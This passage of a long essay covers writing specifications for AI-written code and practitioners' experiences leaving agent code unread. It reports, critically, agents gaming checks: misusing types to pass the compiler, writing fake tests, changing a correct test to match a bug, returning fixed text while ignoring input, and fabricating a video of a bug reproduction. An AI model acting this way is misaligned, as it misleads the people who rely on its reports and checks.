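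A corrected contract needs a number for each request and a record of the shop's earlier replies, `answers`:

```dafny
method Refund(id: int, amount: int) returns (accepted: bool)
  requires amount > 0 && 0 <= refunded <= paid
  modifies this
  ensures refunded <= paid
  ensures id in old(answers) ==>
    accepted == old(answers)[id] &&
    refunded == old(refunded) && answers == old(answers)
  ensures id !in old(answers) ==>
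    accepted == (old(refunded) + amount <= paid) &&
    refunded == old(refunded) + (if accepted then amount else 0) &&
    answers == old(answers)[id := accepted]
{
  if id in answers { return answers[id]; }
  accepted := amount <= paid - refunded;
  if accepted { refunded := refunded + amount; }
  answers := answers[id := accepted];
}
```

If the shop has seen the number before, the method repeats its earlier reply and changes nothing. Otherwise the old rules apply. The contract is now ten lines long, and the body is four. The new rule also means the shop itself must decide what should happen if a second request reuses a number but asks for a different amount. This version repeats the first reply.

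Even experts can leave a requirement out of a specification. IronFleet is a distributed system that its developers verified in Dafny. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fonseca and colleagues found that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. When they disabled the code that recognised repeated requests, the broken program still passed verification.

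### Why specifying can be harder than programming

People often don't know what they want until they see it running. The shop might discover that it needs a rule about repeated requests only after paying someone twice. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu (2026) quotes Max Bittker, who runs a startup that builds training environments for AI models. Bittker has noticed that people without a strong idea of what they want tend to under-specify a task, then keep changing the requirements as they work with the model, "going nowhere in particular".

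A complete specification can also be as long as the program. Keles points out that a person can ask for a simple book club app because the model guesses the details. He argues that without those guesses, the specification could be equivalent to the implementation. Livshits describes a similar problem in *The Specification Spectrum*, which he calls "specification inversion". He says a complete formal specification of a messy real application is often much harder and longer to write than the application itself. He gives no measurements, but the corrected refund contract is a small example.

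Formal conditions are hard to read as well. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. It required that

x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ a and x ∈ b

and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The arrow has to run both ways, so that every shared element must also be in the result. Livshits makes a similar slip in his own example of a property for sorting, which requires only that the numbers be in order.

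Some software has no short statement of what makes it correct. For example, nobody can write down in a few lines when a web page looks right. Livshits notes that even a program whose core has a clear specification still has to work with databases, caches and other people's libraries, which are much harder to analyse. Keles adds that people talk about faster software without saying which inputs matter, and about secure software without defining the threats.

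In other programs the specification is far shorter than the code. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* gives the example of SQL, the language in which programmers query databases. This query asks for each customer's total refunds:

```sql
SELECT customer, SUM(amount) FROM refunds GROUP BY customer;
```

The query leaves out how to find and add up the rows, and in what order to return the customers, so the database can choose the fastest method. The essay predicts the greatest savings in programs that need a lot of optimisation. It also proposes testing whether a specification is precise enough by asking whether a company would accept any program that met it, even one written by its biggest competitor. The original refund contract fails this test, because a competitor could write a program that meets the contract but pays every repeated request.

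The essay acknowledges that precise specifications are hard to write and easy to get wrong. According to the essay, a proof about the whole system should expose mistakes in the specifications of its parts, as with xv6. A person still has to get the specification of the whole system right.

### Specifying in ordinary language

A person who finds formal notation too hard can write the specification in prose, but prose is ambiguous. Lahiri's example is a request to "remove duplicates" from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model will typically implement the first meaning without checking with the user.

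The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra rejected programming in natural language partly for this reason. He wrote that native languages feel natural because people can easily use them to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also thought that people would lose a powerful aid to reasoning if they went back from formal symbols to prose.

Brooker (2025), who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, replies in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* that people have always specified almost all programs in natural language. Customers describe what they need in vague terms, he says, and programmers fill the gaps from experience or ask questions, such as whether a "daily average" is a mean or a median. A conversation with an agent can work the same way. In his view, people arrive at a specification through repeated rounds of conversation, but critics count every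 round after the first as a failure because they imagine a single step from a vague request to a perfect program. He expects people to go back to formal notation for the parts where an exact answer matters.

This is a good account of how people work out what they want. It is less helpful to someone who hopes to stop reading code, because each new round depends on somebody noticing that the program is wrong. Brooker accepts that the error may not be obvious. A customer who wanted a median and received a mean sees a plausible number, and the shop could issue refunds for months before a lost reply exposed the double payment.

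Livshits points out that programmers already rely on code that nobody has fully specified. When they install a library, they seldom read its thousands of lines, relying instead on a brief introduction, a few type signatures and many unwritten assumptions. So it would be unreasonable to demand a complete specification before leaving any code unread. But other users have already run into many of a popular library's faults, whereas nobody has yet used the code an agent has just written.

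### When a specification saves time

Keles argues that the most anyone can gain from a coding agent is the difference between the time it takes to specify a task and the time it takes to do it. For a reviewer, the comparison is with reading the code. Specifying pays when

w + c + u < r

where w is the time to write the specification, c is the time to check that it says what its author meant, u is the time to read whatever it leaves uncovered, and r is the time to read the code to the same confidence.

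If an agent produces n versions of the code and the specification stays the same, people spend w and c only once. The condition becomes w + c + nu < nr, or

n > (w + c) / (r − u)

as long as u is smaller than r.

The hours in this table are illustrative and don't come from a study. They assume that a person can read 200 lines of code an hour.

| | Compression library, 5,000 lines | Layout of an order page, 200 lines |
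|---|---|---|
| Write the specification (w) | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Check it (c) | 2 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Read what it leaves uncovered (u) | 3 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Total | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| Read all the code instead (r) | 25 hours | 1 hour |

For the compression library, two statements cover most of the behaviour. One is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, which agents have proved for zlib. The other is that the library and the format's standard tool can read each other's files. Somebody still has to read the code that handles damaged files and limits memory use, but the total time is about a third of what reading everything would take.

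The order page needs many small rules. For example, the refund button must never cover the price at any width from 320 to 1,920 pixels. Someone also has to look at the finished page, because rules can't establish that it looks right. With these numbers, the rules save time only if an agent produces more than five versions of the page before the rules change, and a redesign would usually change them.

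It would be much quicker to specify the page with a screenshot. But Keles notes that an agent could satisfy that specification by displaying the screenshot itself, with buttons that do nothing. He is certain that a model wouldn't do this, because it infers that the person wants a working page. The model would still have to guess how the page should behave when somebody scrolls or resizes it.

The phrase "to the same confidence" matters because reading is less reliable on harder code. If a fault appears only when two requests arrive at a particular moment, a reviewer might not find it however long they read. Then even a specification that is hard to write can be worth the effort.

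### Specifications that agents choose themselves

If an agent writes the specification as well as the code, the time a person spends writing the specification falls to almost nothing. The person still has to check it, though, and that may take longer because they didn't write it.

In September 2026 Luu reported an experiment in which agents had to decide what to check. GPT-5.6 Sol again implemented Zstd from its standard, this time only in Rust. Luu tried 26 prompt conditions, most of which added a short instruction to use a technique or tool, such as test-driven development, QuickCheck, Lean 4 or Verus. Four more conditions gave the agents a "skill", a file of longer instructions that they could open. Each condition had 160 runs, half at medium effort and half at a higher setting. Luu scored each condition by the share of its programs that passed every hidden test.

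No condition did much better than the rest, and giving no instruction ranked above 21 of the other 29 conditions. The order isn't reliable, since "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, ranked slightly above no instruction. But the results give little reason to think that naming a technique makes an agent's code more correct.

Agents mostly used the techniques superficially and relied on ordinary tests. With Verus, they proved separate statements and didn't verify any of the decoder's code. One such statement was that a valid index stayed within bounds after an operation, which is worth knowing, but the bugs weren't in the indexes. Another proof only restated its own assumption that three numbers were each greater than zero and no larger than a limit called `window`.

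That statement is a vacuous property. Any program would satisfy it, so the reader learns nothing from checking it. A contract is just as empty if it has no postcondition or if its preconditions contradict each other. If the original refund contract also required `amount > paid` and `amount <= paid - refunded`, no call could meet both conditions, and Dafny would accept any body. Silva and colleagues look for such contradictions by adding the statement `assert false` to the end of a proof. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions can't all be true.

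The property-based tests in Luu's experiment also checked little. In 63 of the 160 QuickCheck runs, the agent checked only one property. Random inputs usually weren't valid Zstd files, so they tested little more than the code that rejects bad input. In the fuzzing condition, agents generated properly structured inputs in only 10 of 160 runs, but about half of those 10 found real bugs.

Agents also chose examples that hid their mistakes. Zstd stores some data in reverse order, and agents often got the direction wrong. Several tested the direction with palindromes, which are the same both ways. In one run, the agent had identified the reversal as a risk and audited it, but its test used a palindrome and the bug remained.

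The highest-scoring condition used a skill that Luu had written in a couple of minutes. Its instructions were to list likely mistakes and plausible misreadings of the standard, then choose examples where those readings give different results. Agents ignored some of the instructions, and the condition's lead over the others may be due to chance.

Nobody in this experiment gave the agents a specification beyond the Zstd standard or told them which properties mattered, so it tests only how well agents decide what to specify. Agents may do much better once somebody has chosen what to prove, since Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem it was given in Serbanuta and colleagues' experiment. In Luu's experience, writing a few more sentences after looking at what an agent has done also often improves its tests considerably.

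The person's own skill seems to matter as well. TLA+ is a language for specifying how a system may behave over time. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* reports that beginners who use AI to write TLA+ specifications get poor results, though its author had argued a year earlier that AI greatly helps people who already know the language. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) had models translate natural language into TLA+. At best, 26.6% of the runs produced valid TLA+ and 8.6% passed a check of how the specification behaves.

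### A board game with unclear rules

Zstd has an unusually clear written standard. Guards of Atlantis 2, the board game on which Luu's agents scored close to zero, has much less orderly rules. One card lets a player attack a neighbouring unit and then "repeat once on a different enemy hero". Units can be heroes or minions, so "a different enemy hero" suggests that the first target must also have been a hero. But according to a note on the card, the player may repeat the attack even after attacking a minion. Other cards use the same wording without the note, and players are supposed to know that the same rule applies to those cards.

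The game's designer insists that players read every card exactly as written. This is right for many cards but gives the wrong result for others, and the printed rules don't explain how to tell which are which. Luu therefore also gave the agents an unofficial FAQ, player comments and a collection of opening moves, but these weren't enough.

The obstacle was that the rules were unclear, not that there were too many of them. Models can implement some other board games, such as Azul, from a single request, and Luu says they can easily handle a much more complex game than Guards of Atlantis 2 if its rules are clear. An agent that turned the Guards of Atlantis 2 rules into a formal specification would face the same problem, because it would first have to decide what the designer meant.

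Luu had already built a playable version with older models, which spent a month or two comparing the rules with the other material. Eventually the models stopped making progress. They would correct one rule and break another, and sometimes they changed a correct test to match a mistake. Another programmer, Pedro Oliveira, had implemented the game separately. When he and Luu compared their versions, they found about ten bugs in each, but the comparison couldn't reveal mistakes that both versions shared.

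### Checking a specification

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A person or a tool can still show that one is wrong, often before any code exists.

The simplest way to check a specification is to try it on examples. It should accept the right answer for each example and reject wrong ones. For the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the common elements are 2 and 3, and the specification that GPT-4 wrote accepts that answer. But it also accepts an empty result, which shows that it is too weak.

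A specification can also be too strict. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that should switch the case of a letter and leave other characters unchanged. A model wrote a specification that excluded some valid inputs, such as "+". The specification was also too loose. It required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q", and it allowed any result for every other input. The code still passed verification.

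Examples used to test a specification have to include awkward cases. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gave models 581 specification-writing tasks based on programming contest problems. Inputs that contestants had written to break each other's programs exposed faulty specifications that the official tests missed. When a language model judged the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that the researchers found by running them.

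A tool can test the specification of an existing program by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification. *MutDafny* (2025) describes such a tool for Dafny. According to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the tool's developers tried it on 794 programs. They then examined by hand 284 changes that still passed verification, in 24 of those programs, and found five programs with weak postconditions. Somebody has to examine these changes because a change may make no difference to what the program does.

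Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, removes most of that work by looking for two programs that both satisfy the specification but give different answers. In one example, the program was meant to calculate the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but the postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns zero, and Dafny accepted it. The tool then ran both programs on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The original returned 462 and the replacement returned 0.

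The tool can also prove that no such pair exists. For a precondition P and a postcondition Q, Dafny has to prove that

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

for every input x. This means that any two answers the specification allows for the same input must be equal.

The researchers applied these checks to 3,910 verified methods from two public collections and found that 85% of the specifications were weak. People had labelled the 218 specifications in one collection by hand and got 20 wrong, 19 of them by calling a weak specification strong. If most specifications in collections built for research allow wrong answers, verifying an agent's code means little until somebody has checked the specification too.

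Some specifications are weak on purpose, like the SQL query that doesn't specify the order of the customers. A specification can also be wrong even if it allows only one answer. The original refund contract, for example, would count as strong because it determines the result of every call, including the repeated one. Breaking the program wouldn't have exposed the contract's fault unless the code already ignored repeated requests, as IronFleet's code did.

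A second, independent reading of the request helps to find a rule that is missing from both the code and the specification. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had pairs of models read the same descriptions of who may join a clinical trial. One model turned the numerical limits into a formal condition, the other wrote a program from its own reading, and Dafny checked whether the condition and the program agreed. When the same model did both jobs, they agreed for 59.3% of the descriptions. For the pair with the newest models, they agreed for only 34.4%, and many of the two models' readings contradicted each other.

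Maji had told one model to read the text literally and the other to work out what the doctors intended, which probably caused some of the disagreement. Still, each disagreement identifies a passage that a person should clarify. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the two versions may not be independent. In one case the second model passed by calling the first model's condition. In another arm of Luu's Zstd experiment, agents were supposed to compare independent versions of the same code, but when they tried, they usually wrote the same code twice, including the bug.

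When a request can be read in two ways, somebody has to choose between them, but the choice doesn't require formal notation. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several programs from a request and looks for inputs on which they give different answers. It then asks the user about one of those answers. If the request is for the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, the result should contain each shared element only once, and TiCoder discards the programs that repeat elements. In a small study with 15 professional developers and short benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that the developers judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

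The same method could find the missing refund rule if at least one of the programs ignored repeated requests. The system could then ask the shop whether a customer whose browser sends the same request for 40 twice should receive 40 or 80.

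## What programmers report who rely on checks instead of reading

Some programmers already leave most of their agents' code unread, and a few have written about the results. Some were pleased, while others gave up or found faults that the checks had missed. Their accounts cover whole projects, unlike experiments on short tasks, but nobody controlled the conditions, and much of the evidence is one person's judgement.

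### Reviewing signatures in Scala

In *Type signatures as the human-AI contract*, a forum post from early 2026, a programmer describes a year of building production systems in Scala. Agents write more than 90% of the code. The programmer reviews the type signatures and leaves the function bodies to the agents. For the shop, such a signature might be

```scala
def refund(id: OrderId, amount: Cents): IO[Either[RefundError, Receipt]]
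```

As in Haskell, `IO` marks side effects. `Either` works like Rust's `Result` and holds either an error or a receipt.

The programmer's previous version of the system was in Kotlin, and agents wrote so much tidy-looking code for it that the programmer "got lazy" about reading it. Some of that code passed review and then broke in production, so the programmer rewrote the whole system in Scala with strict signatures.

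It is hard to tell how much the signatures helped. Kotlin is statically typed, like Scala, so the faulty Kotlin code had already passed a type checker. Older models had struggled with Scala's types, so the rewrite used newer ones, which may explain part of any improvement. The rewritten system was at most about three months old, and the programmer doesn't say how many incidents either version had.

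This system, too, has checks besides signatures: end-to-end tests, a human testing team, and releases that reach a few users first and are quick to undo. About once every one or two days, by a rough estimate, the programmer still catches an agent "swallowing" an error, which means discarding it so that the program continues as if nothing had gone wrong. A refund function with exactly the signature above could swallow the bank's error and return a receipt, so somebody has to read the body or test that case.

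Another programmer in the thread, who writes scientific software, agreed that strong types help a lot but saw no general benefit from Scala's functional style, which avoids hidden changes to a program's state. This programmer had also tried many instructions telling the AI not to swallow errors, but none worked completely, and now uses a separate review stage to look for swallowed errors.

They also disagreed about repeated code. The Scala programmer doesn't let agents create shared helper functions without approval, because agents in separate sessions kept writing their own versions of the same helper. The critic had a large Python project, mostly written by a model, in which the same logic appeared in many places. Changing that logic was painful because the model didn't find every copy. A type checker would have flagged the missed copies only if the change affected a type.

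The critic's last objection was about operations whose input and output have the same type. If a function takes a price and returns a discounted price, the type checker accepts a program that applies the discount twice or not at all. The Scala programmer conceded this point. The critic reviews every AI-written project except tiny ones, because repairing a neglected project nearly always takes more effort than paying attention to it would have.

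### Types that agents work around

Justin Le does all of his programming in Haskell and has used agents for much of it since the beginning of 2026. He has the compiler treat warnings as errors and adds linter rules and tests. His *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types* (2026) describes how agents get around these checks, often without using a type escape.

In one example, a type lists the errors that a web service can report. One is "unknown user", which includes text for the user's name. An agent needed to report an invalid group, which wasn't on the list. It should have added a new kind of error, but it reported an unknown user and put "Invalid group" in the text. Other agents reported a database error with the code −1. The function's signature is the same in every case, so a reviewer who read only signatures would see nothing wrong. But code that responds to unknown users, perhaps by asking them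 to register, would now also run when a group is invalid.

Agents also abandon types that a person has planned. If the plan requires a list that can't be empty, an agent may use an ordinary list and add a check, because using the planned type would require changing more code. Le accepts that a plan may need to change, but he wants the agent to discuss it first.

He finds misused types among the hardest faults to catch in review. A diff highlights the lines that changed, so it doesn't highlight a type that should have changed but didn't.

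Le's main remedy is to leave no loose fields in a type, for instance by using `UserName` instead of plain text. He also uses hooks to flag edits that suppress warnings. He designs the important types himself or spends a separate session planning them, because he has rarely seen Claude Opus 4.8 produce adequate types for a real product. He still hopes that Haskell will suit agents well. He gives no counts, so we can't tell how often these faults occur.

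In March 2026 another Haskell user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a program that reads XML schemas, which define what an XML document may contain, and generates Haskell code from them. *Bootstrapping XML schema definitions with Claude Opus 4.6* reports that everything seemed great until the user looked at the code. Every data type was a wrapper around optional text, and the function that was supposed to generate code ignored the schema it was given and returned a fixed block of text.

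A function that turns a schema into text has the same signature whether or not it uses the schema, so the type checker reported no error. The user found the fault by reading the code, though a test with two different schemas would also have exposed it. According to the post, this way of working is worthwhile only with "an impeccable, readable test suite", or for people who don't care about quality.

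In the forum thread *Haskell 💜 Vibes* (2026), a programmer who has used models with Haskell, Python, Rust and TypeScript agrees that types are useful for stating rules, but hasn't found generated Haskell particularly more reliable than generated code in the other languages. Another participant now has to review junior colleagues' changes much more carefully. These colleagues used to struggle with a task and learn from it, which made their work easy to trust, but now they give the task to Claude and submit the result. The reviewer had recently merged a change that contained a basic misunderstanding.

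### Leaving Haskell for Python

Scarf, whose software handles downloads of open-source packages, ran on Haskell for seven years. Its founder, Avi Press, serves on the board of the Haskell Foundation. In *After 7 years in production, Scarf has reluctantly moved away from Haskell*, Press (2026) says that the type system caught real bugs. Scarf stopped using Haskell because of long build times.

An agent might draft a change in a few minutes and then wait 15 minutes while the compiler built the project from scratch. With saved results from an earlier build, compiling a small change could take 20 seconds. But Press wanted several agents to work at once, each in its own copy of the project, and each new copy might need a full build.

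Scarf now writes all new features of its main API in Python and is gradually moving old ones over. Press argues that models avoid many mistakes while writing the code, so a compiler that catches mistakes afterwards is less useful than it used to be. He says the loss of type safety "hasn't been noticeable in any concrete way yet". Scarf has more tests than ever, although he warns that agents sometimes write fake ones. Changes normally still go through review before Scarf merges them, but it can ship some fully automatically.

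Press admits that no single figure measures the benefit. The number of pull requests did not obviously rise. His best evidence is that a bug fix is sometimes live before he finishes the call with the customer. He doesn't compare the number of bugs before and after the move.

One user in the Haskell forum's thread about Scarf's move to Python has about 330,000 lines of Haskell that compile from scratch in under three minutes with optimisation turned off. The user suspected that one of Scarf's database libraries was slowing its builds, but Press replied that his team had hardly been using it by the end. The user could understand moving to a typed language that compiles quickly, but found the choice of Python "baffling". The objection is fair, because trying a language like that would have shown whether Scarf needed to give up static types at all. Scarf is keeping its gateway, which has to be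 fast, in Haskell.

José Valim, who created the programming language Elixir, wants languages to offer stronger guarantees now that agents write the code. Many languages work out types by themselves because people find type signatures tedious to write. In *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*, Valim (2026) points out that this tedium isn't a problem for agents, and that explicit signatures give both the compiler and the reader more information. Explicit signatures also allow more expressive types, because a compiler can generally check more kinds of types than it can work out.

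Valim suggests combining four approaches: languages in which invalid states are hard to express, static checks such as types and proofs, runtime protections, and tests. He doesn't expect people to prove all software correct, and he is offering reflections rather than reporting on a project. Press's experience suggests that the time agents spend waiting for a check also matters. Le's experience suggests that an agent can write out every type in full and still choose the wrong ones.

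### Reading the tests instead of the code

David MacIver, who created Hypothesis, had Claude write some Rust macros, which are code that generates other code. MacIver (2026) says he probably couldn't have written them himself. He decided what the macros should do, then worked through the ways they could go wrong and made sure each had a test. His team reviews tests at least as thoroughly as code and requires the tests to run every line of code. He is happy with the macros, although he doesn't fully understand all their code.

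Logic, which works in TypeScript, also requires tests that run 100% of the lines, but it doesn't take this to mean that the code has no bugs. For example, four tests can run every line of the original Python version of the refund function: a refund of zero, a refund on a payment that the shop hasn't captured, a refund of 150 on a payment of 100, and a refund of 60. All four pass, but none makes a second refund.

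Careful reading may not be a realistic alternative to tests for someone who couldn't have written the code. Ronacher has noticed people using agents to work with difficult technologies that many developers used to avoid, so more people may now be in this position.

### A shell parser and a corpus of commands

In *Software 2.0*, Stannard says he rarely reads the code of ShellSyntaxTree, a library that parses bash and PowerShell commands. His AI assistant, Netclaw, uses the library's output in a security check to decide whether a command matches one that a person has already approved, such as `git pull`. If the library parses a command incorrectly, Netclaw may run something that nobody approved.

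The main check is a corpus of thousands of commands with the expected result for each. Stannard's team took the bash commands from real use of Netclaw and removed private details, then wrote PowerShell versions of the same kinds of commands. The corpus runs in under a minute. When a command is too complex to analyse, the library refuses it and warns Netclaw. With these checks in place, Stannard has left an agent working alone for two and a half days.

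He still spends a lot of time on the specifications and on collecting examples and counter-examples. He also reads the guide for programmers who use the library and watches for unnecessary approval requests. The library sometimes gets worse at something it used to do correctly, and his team then adds the failing commands to the corpus.

Netclaw has thousands of active installations, but Stannard gives no figure for how often the library misreads a command. The corpus comes from ordinary use, so it is weaker evidence about commands an attacker wrote to confuse the parser.

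Stannard doesn't recommend this approach for most software, and he thinks people should read most AI-written code. His library has a narrow job, tests that are easy to run, and a user he controls, so he learns about failures quickly. Most applications handle private data and connect to other systems, which take a lot of work to verify.

### A chip maker without code review

Luu worked until 2013 at Centaur, which designed x86 processors, the type in most PCs. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu explains that engineers there relied on randomised tests and reviewed each other's work only when somebody wanted a second opinion on a tricky part. The company had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests around the clock. About 80% of the machines generated and ran new tests. The rest reran old ones, and a full pass took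 three months. One or two engineers sorted through the failures.

According to Luu, Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. This shows that a team can produce very reliable work without routine review, but it isn't evidence about agents, because people wrote all of Centaur's designs. Centaur also had an unusually clear standard to meet, because an x86 processor has to run existing programs correctly. Luu reports that the method has since worked on every kind of software that people said it wouldn't work on.

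Telling an agent to write tests isn't enough to replace reading its code. A compiler engineer whom Luu quotes describes models' tests as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Luu reports that fuzzers written by models find real bugs within minutes but miss basic cases unless a person directs them. Luu warns that with hundreds or thousands of changes a day, "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade", and hasn't yet found a way for agents to keep improving their own tests without outside feedback.

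Agents can also fake a check. In 2025 Luu asked one to find the change that caused a bug in a user interface. The agent produced a convincing video of the feature working before a certain change and failing after it. Luu then tried this by hand and found that the agent had fabricated the video in an artificial browser environment. At Luu's current company, agents turn customers' complaints into proposed fixes, and a person reviews every fix.

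### Translating Bun into Rust

The largest of these projects is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code to Rust from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Sumner wanted Rust's compiler to rule out many of the memory errors that kept recurring. The translation took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of model use, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

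Bun's tests, which make more than a million comparisons, were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. For each piece of code, two more copies of Claude saw only the diff and looked for reasons it was wrong. In one case they found that the new code passed memory to a C library and then freed it while the library was still using it. The Rust compiler had accepted this because it can't check what a C library does.

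Besides using these checks, Sumner read the guide for translating Zig into Rust, checked the AI reviewers' work, confirmed that the tests were really running, and compared much of the old and new code side by side.

The translation caused 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the Zig code had a call inside an assertion, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Claude translated it into a Rust assertion that looks almost identical, but Rust leaves this kind out of release builds, along with any call inside it. As a result, developers' pages sometimes stopped updating correctly, although debug builds still worked. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old version. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one used 609 MB.

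About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI produced a week after the merge, identified about 9,300 unsafe places that the team could make safe and about 4,000 that would remain. It also found functions wrongly declared safe. A reviewer who looks only at the unsafe blocks would wrongly trust those functions.

Liu (2026) objects that no human has read the whole codebase, and that tests check only known behaviour. Tests may miss mistakes in how the program handles errors or simultaneous operations. The regressions support this, although the port has since run on a very large scale. Willison (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude Code for traces of the port and found the names of 563 of Bun's Rust files.

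Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, reports a much worse result. He asked GPT-6 Astra to build a version of Python with two new features and let it decide how to organise the work. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had produced a lot of code but "absolutely nothing of value". He suspects that training rewards models for finishing long tasks and hardly penalises bad code.

Part of the difference may be that Bun's tests covered the program Claude was translating, whereas Python's existing tests didn't specify how the new features should behave. But Sumner also supervised his agents closely and used another model, while Ronacher deliberately left his agents alone.

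### What the successful projects share

| Project | Checks | What people read | What went wrong | Figures given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production system in Scala | Types, tests, gradual releases | Signatures, some code | Swallowed errors, duplicate helpers | One swallowed error every day or two |
| Le's projects in Haskell | Types, linter, tests | Types, plans and changes | Agents misused or dropped types | None |
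| XML schema tool in Haskell | Types, tests | Code | Generator ignored its input | None |
| Scarf's API, from Haskell to Python | Mainly tests | Most changes | Slow builds before the move | No clear rise in pull requests |
| ShellSyntaxTree, for .NET | Corpus of commands | Specifications, examples, user guide | Some regressions | Thousands of commands checked in under a minute |
| Centaur's processors, designed by people | Randomised tests | Tricky parts, test failures | Rare bugs | Under one significant bug a year |
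| Bun, from Zig to Rust | Types, old tests, AI reviewers | Translation guide, AI reviews, much of the code | 19 known regressions | 128 bugs fixed; 11 days; $165,000 |
| Python with new features | Not described | Code, afterwards | Nothing usable | 35 hours, 4 billion tokens |

Static types don't separate the successes from the failures. The XML schema tool was written in Haskell, which is statically typed, and still didn't work, while Scarf stopped using static types in new work and has noticed no harm so far.

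ShellSyntaxTree, Centaur and Bun each had a source of right answers that didn't depend on the new code: a corpus, an established standard, or an older program's tests. The agents that converted zlib to Lean also had zlib's existing tests. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing*, Anthropic advises giving agents that work on scientific software a reference implementation or an existing test suite. The Scala system fits this pattern less neatly, but its testing team and first users also judge the results independently of the agent.

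A source of right answers isn't enough unless somebody turns it into good tests. The agents in Luu's Zstd experiment had a clear written standard, and many still chose tests that hid their mistakes. At Centaur, half the engineers worked only on writing good tests.

Types may also prevent errors that old tests miss. Bun had a huge test suite, constant fuzzing and special tools for finding memory errors, but they kept appearing. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors, and Rust's automatic clean-up fixed several memory leaks.

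Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who thinks people underrate the Bun project when they say it was easy because the agents had an older program to compare against. Dix thinks AI can produce and refine very complex software if people build a way to verify it and direct it properly. That may be true, but a new application has no older version to define the correct results, so the shop would still have to decide how to treat repeated refund requests.

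Checks also don't preserve people's understanding of a program. Willison quotes Florian Herrengt's description of a team that has failed several times to fix a bug. The person responsible for the feature doesn't know where its data comes from and has to ask Claude. Sumner reduced this risk by keeping the Rust code so close to the Zig version that anyone who understood one could follow the other. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team still reviews critical changes by hand and relies more on automated review for the outer layers of the product.

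### How far to trust these accounts

Most of these programmers chose a language or method they already liked, and several have a stake in the outcome. The Scala programmer was writing for other Scala programmers. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model that translated it. Press is more credible on this point, because his conclusion goes against a language he has promoted for years.

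People also seldom write about failures or abandoned projects. A survey can partly correct for this. Wiltz (2026) reports in *Python Typing Survey 2026* that, among 1,794 respondents, the use of type annotations changed little over three years, despite the enthusiasm for types in AI-written code. However, people who answer a survey about types probably used them already.

The published figures mostly measure how much agents produced. Willison (2026) reports that agents made 29,684 commits in the first three weeks of an official emulator for Amazon's cloud services, but that count doesn't show how much people had to read. None of these eight accounts includes measurements of review time before and after the change. Luu comes closest to quantifying the effort needed to work without review, with a rough estimate that Centaur spent 55% of its effort on testing.
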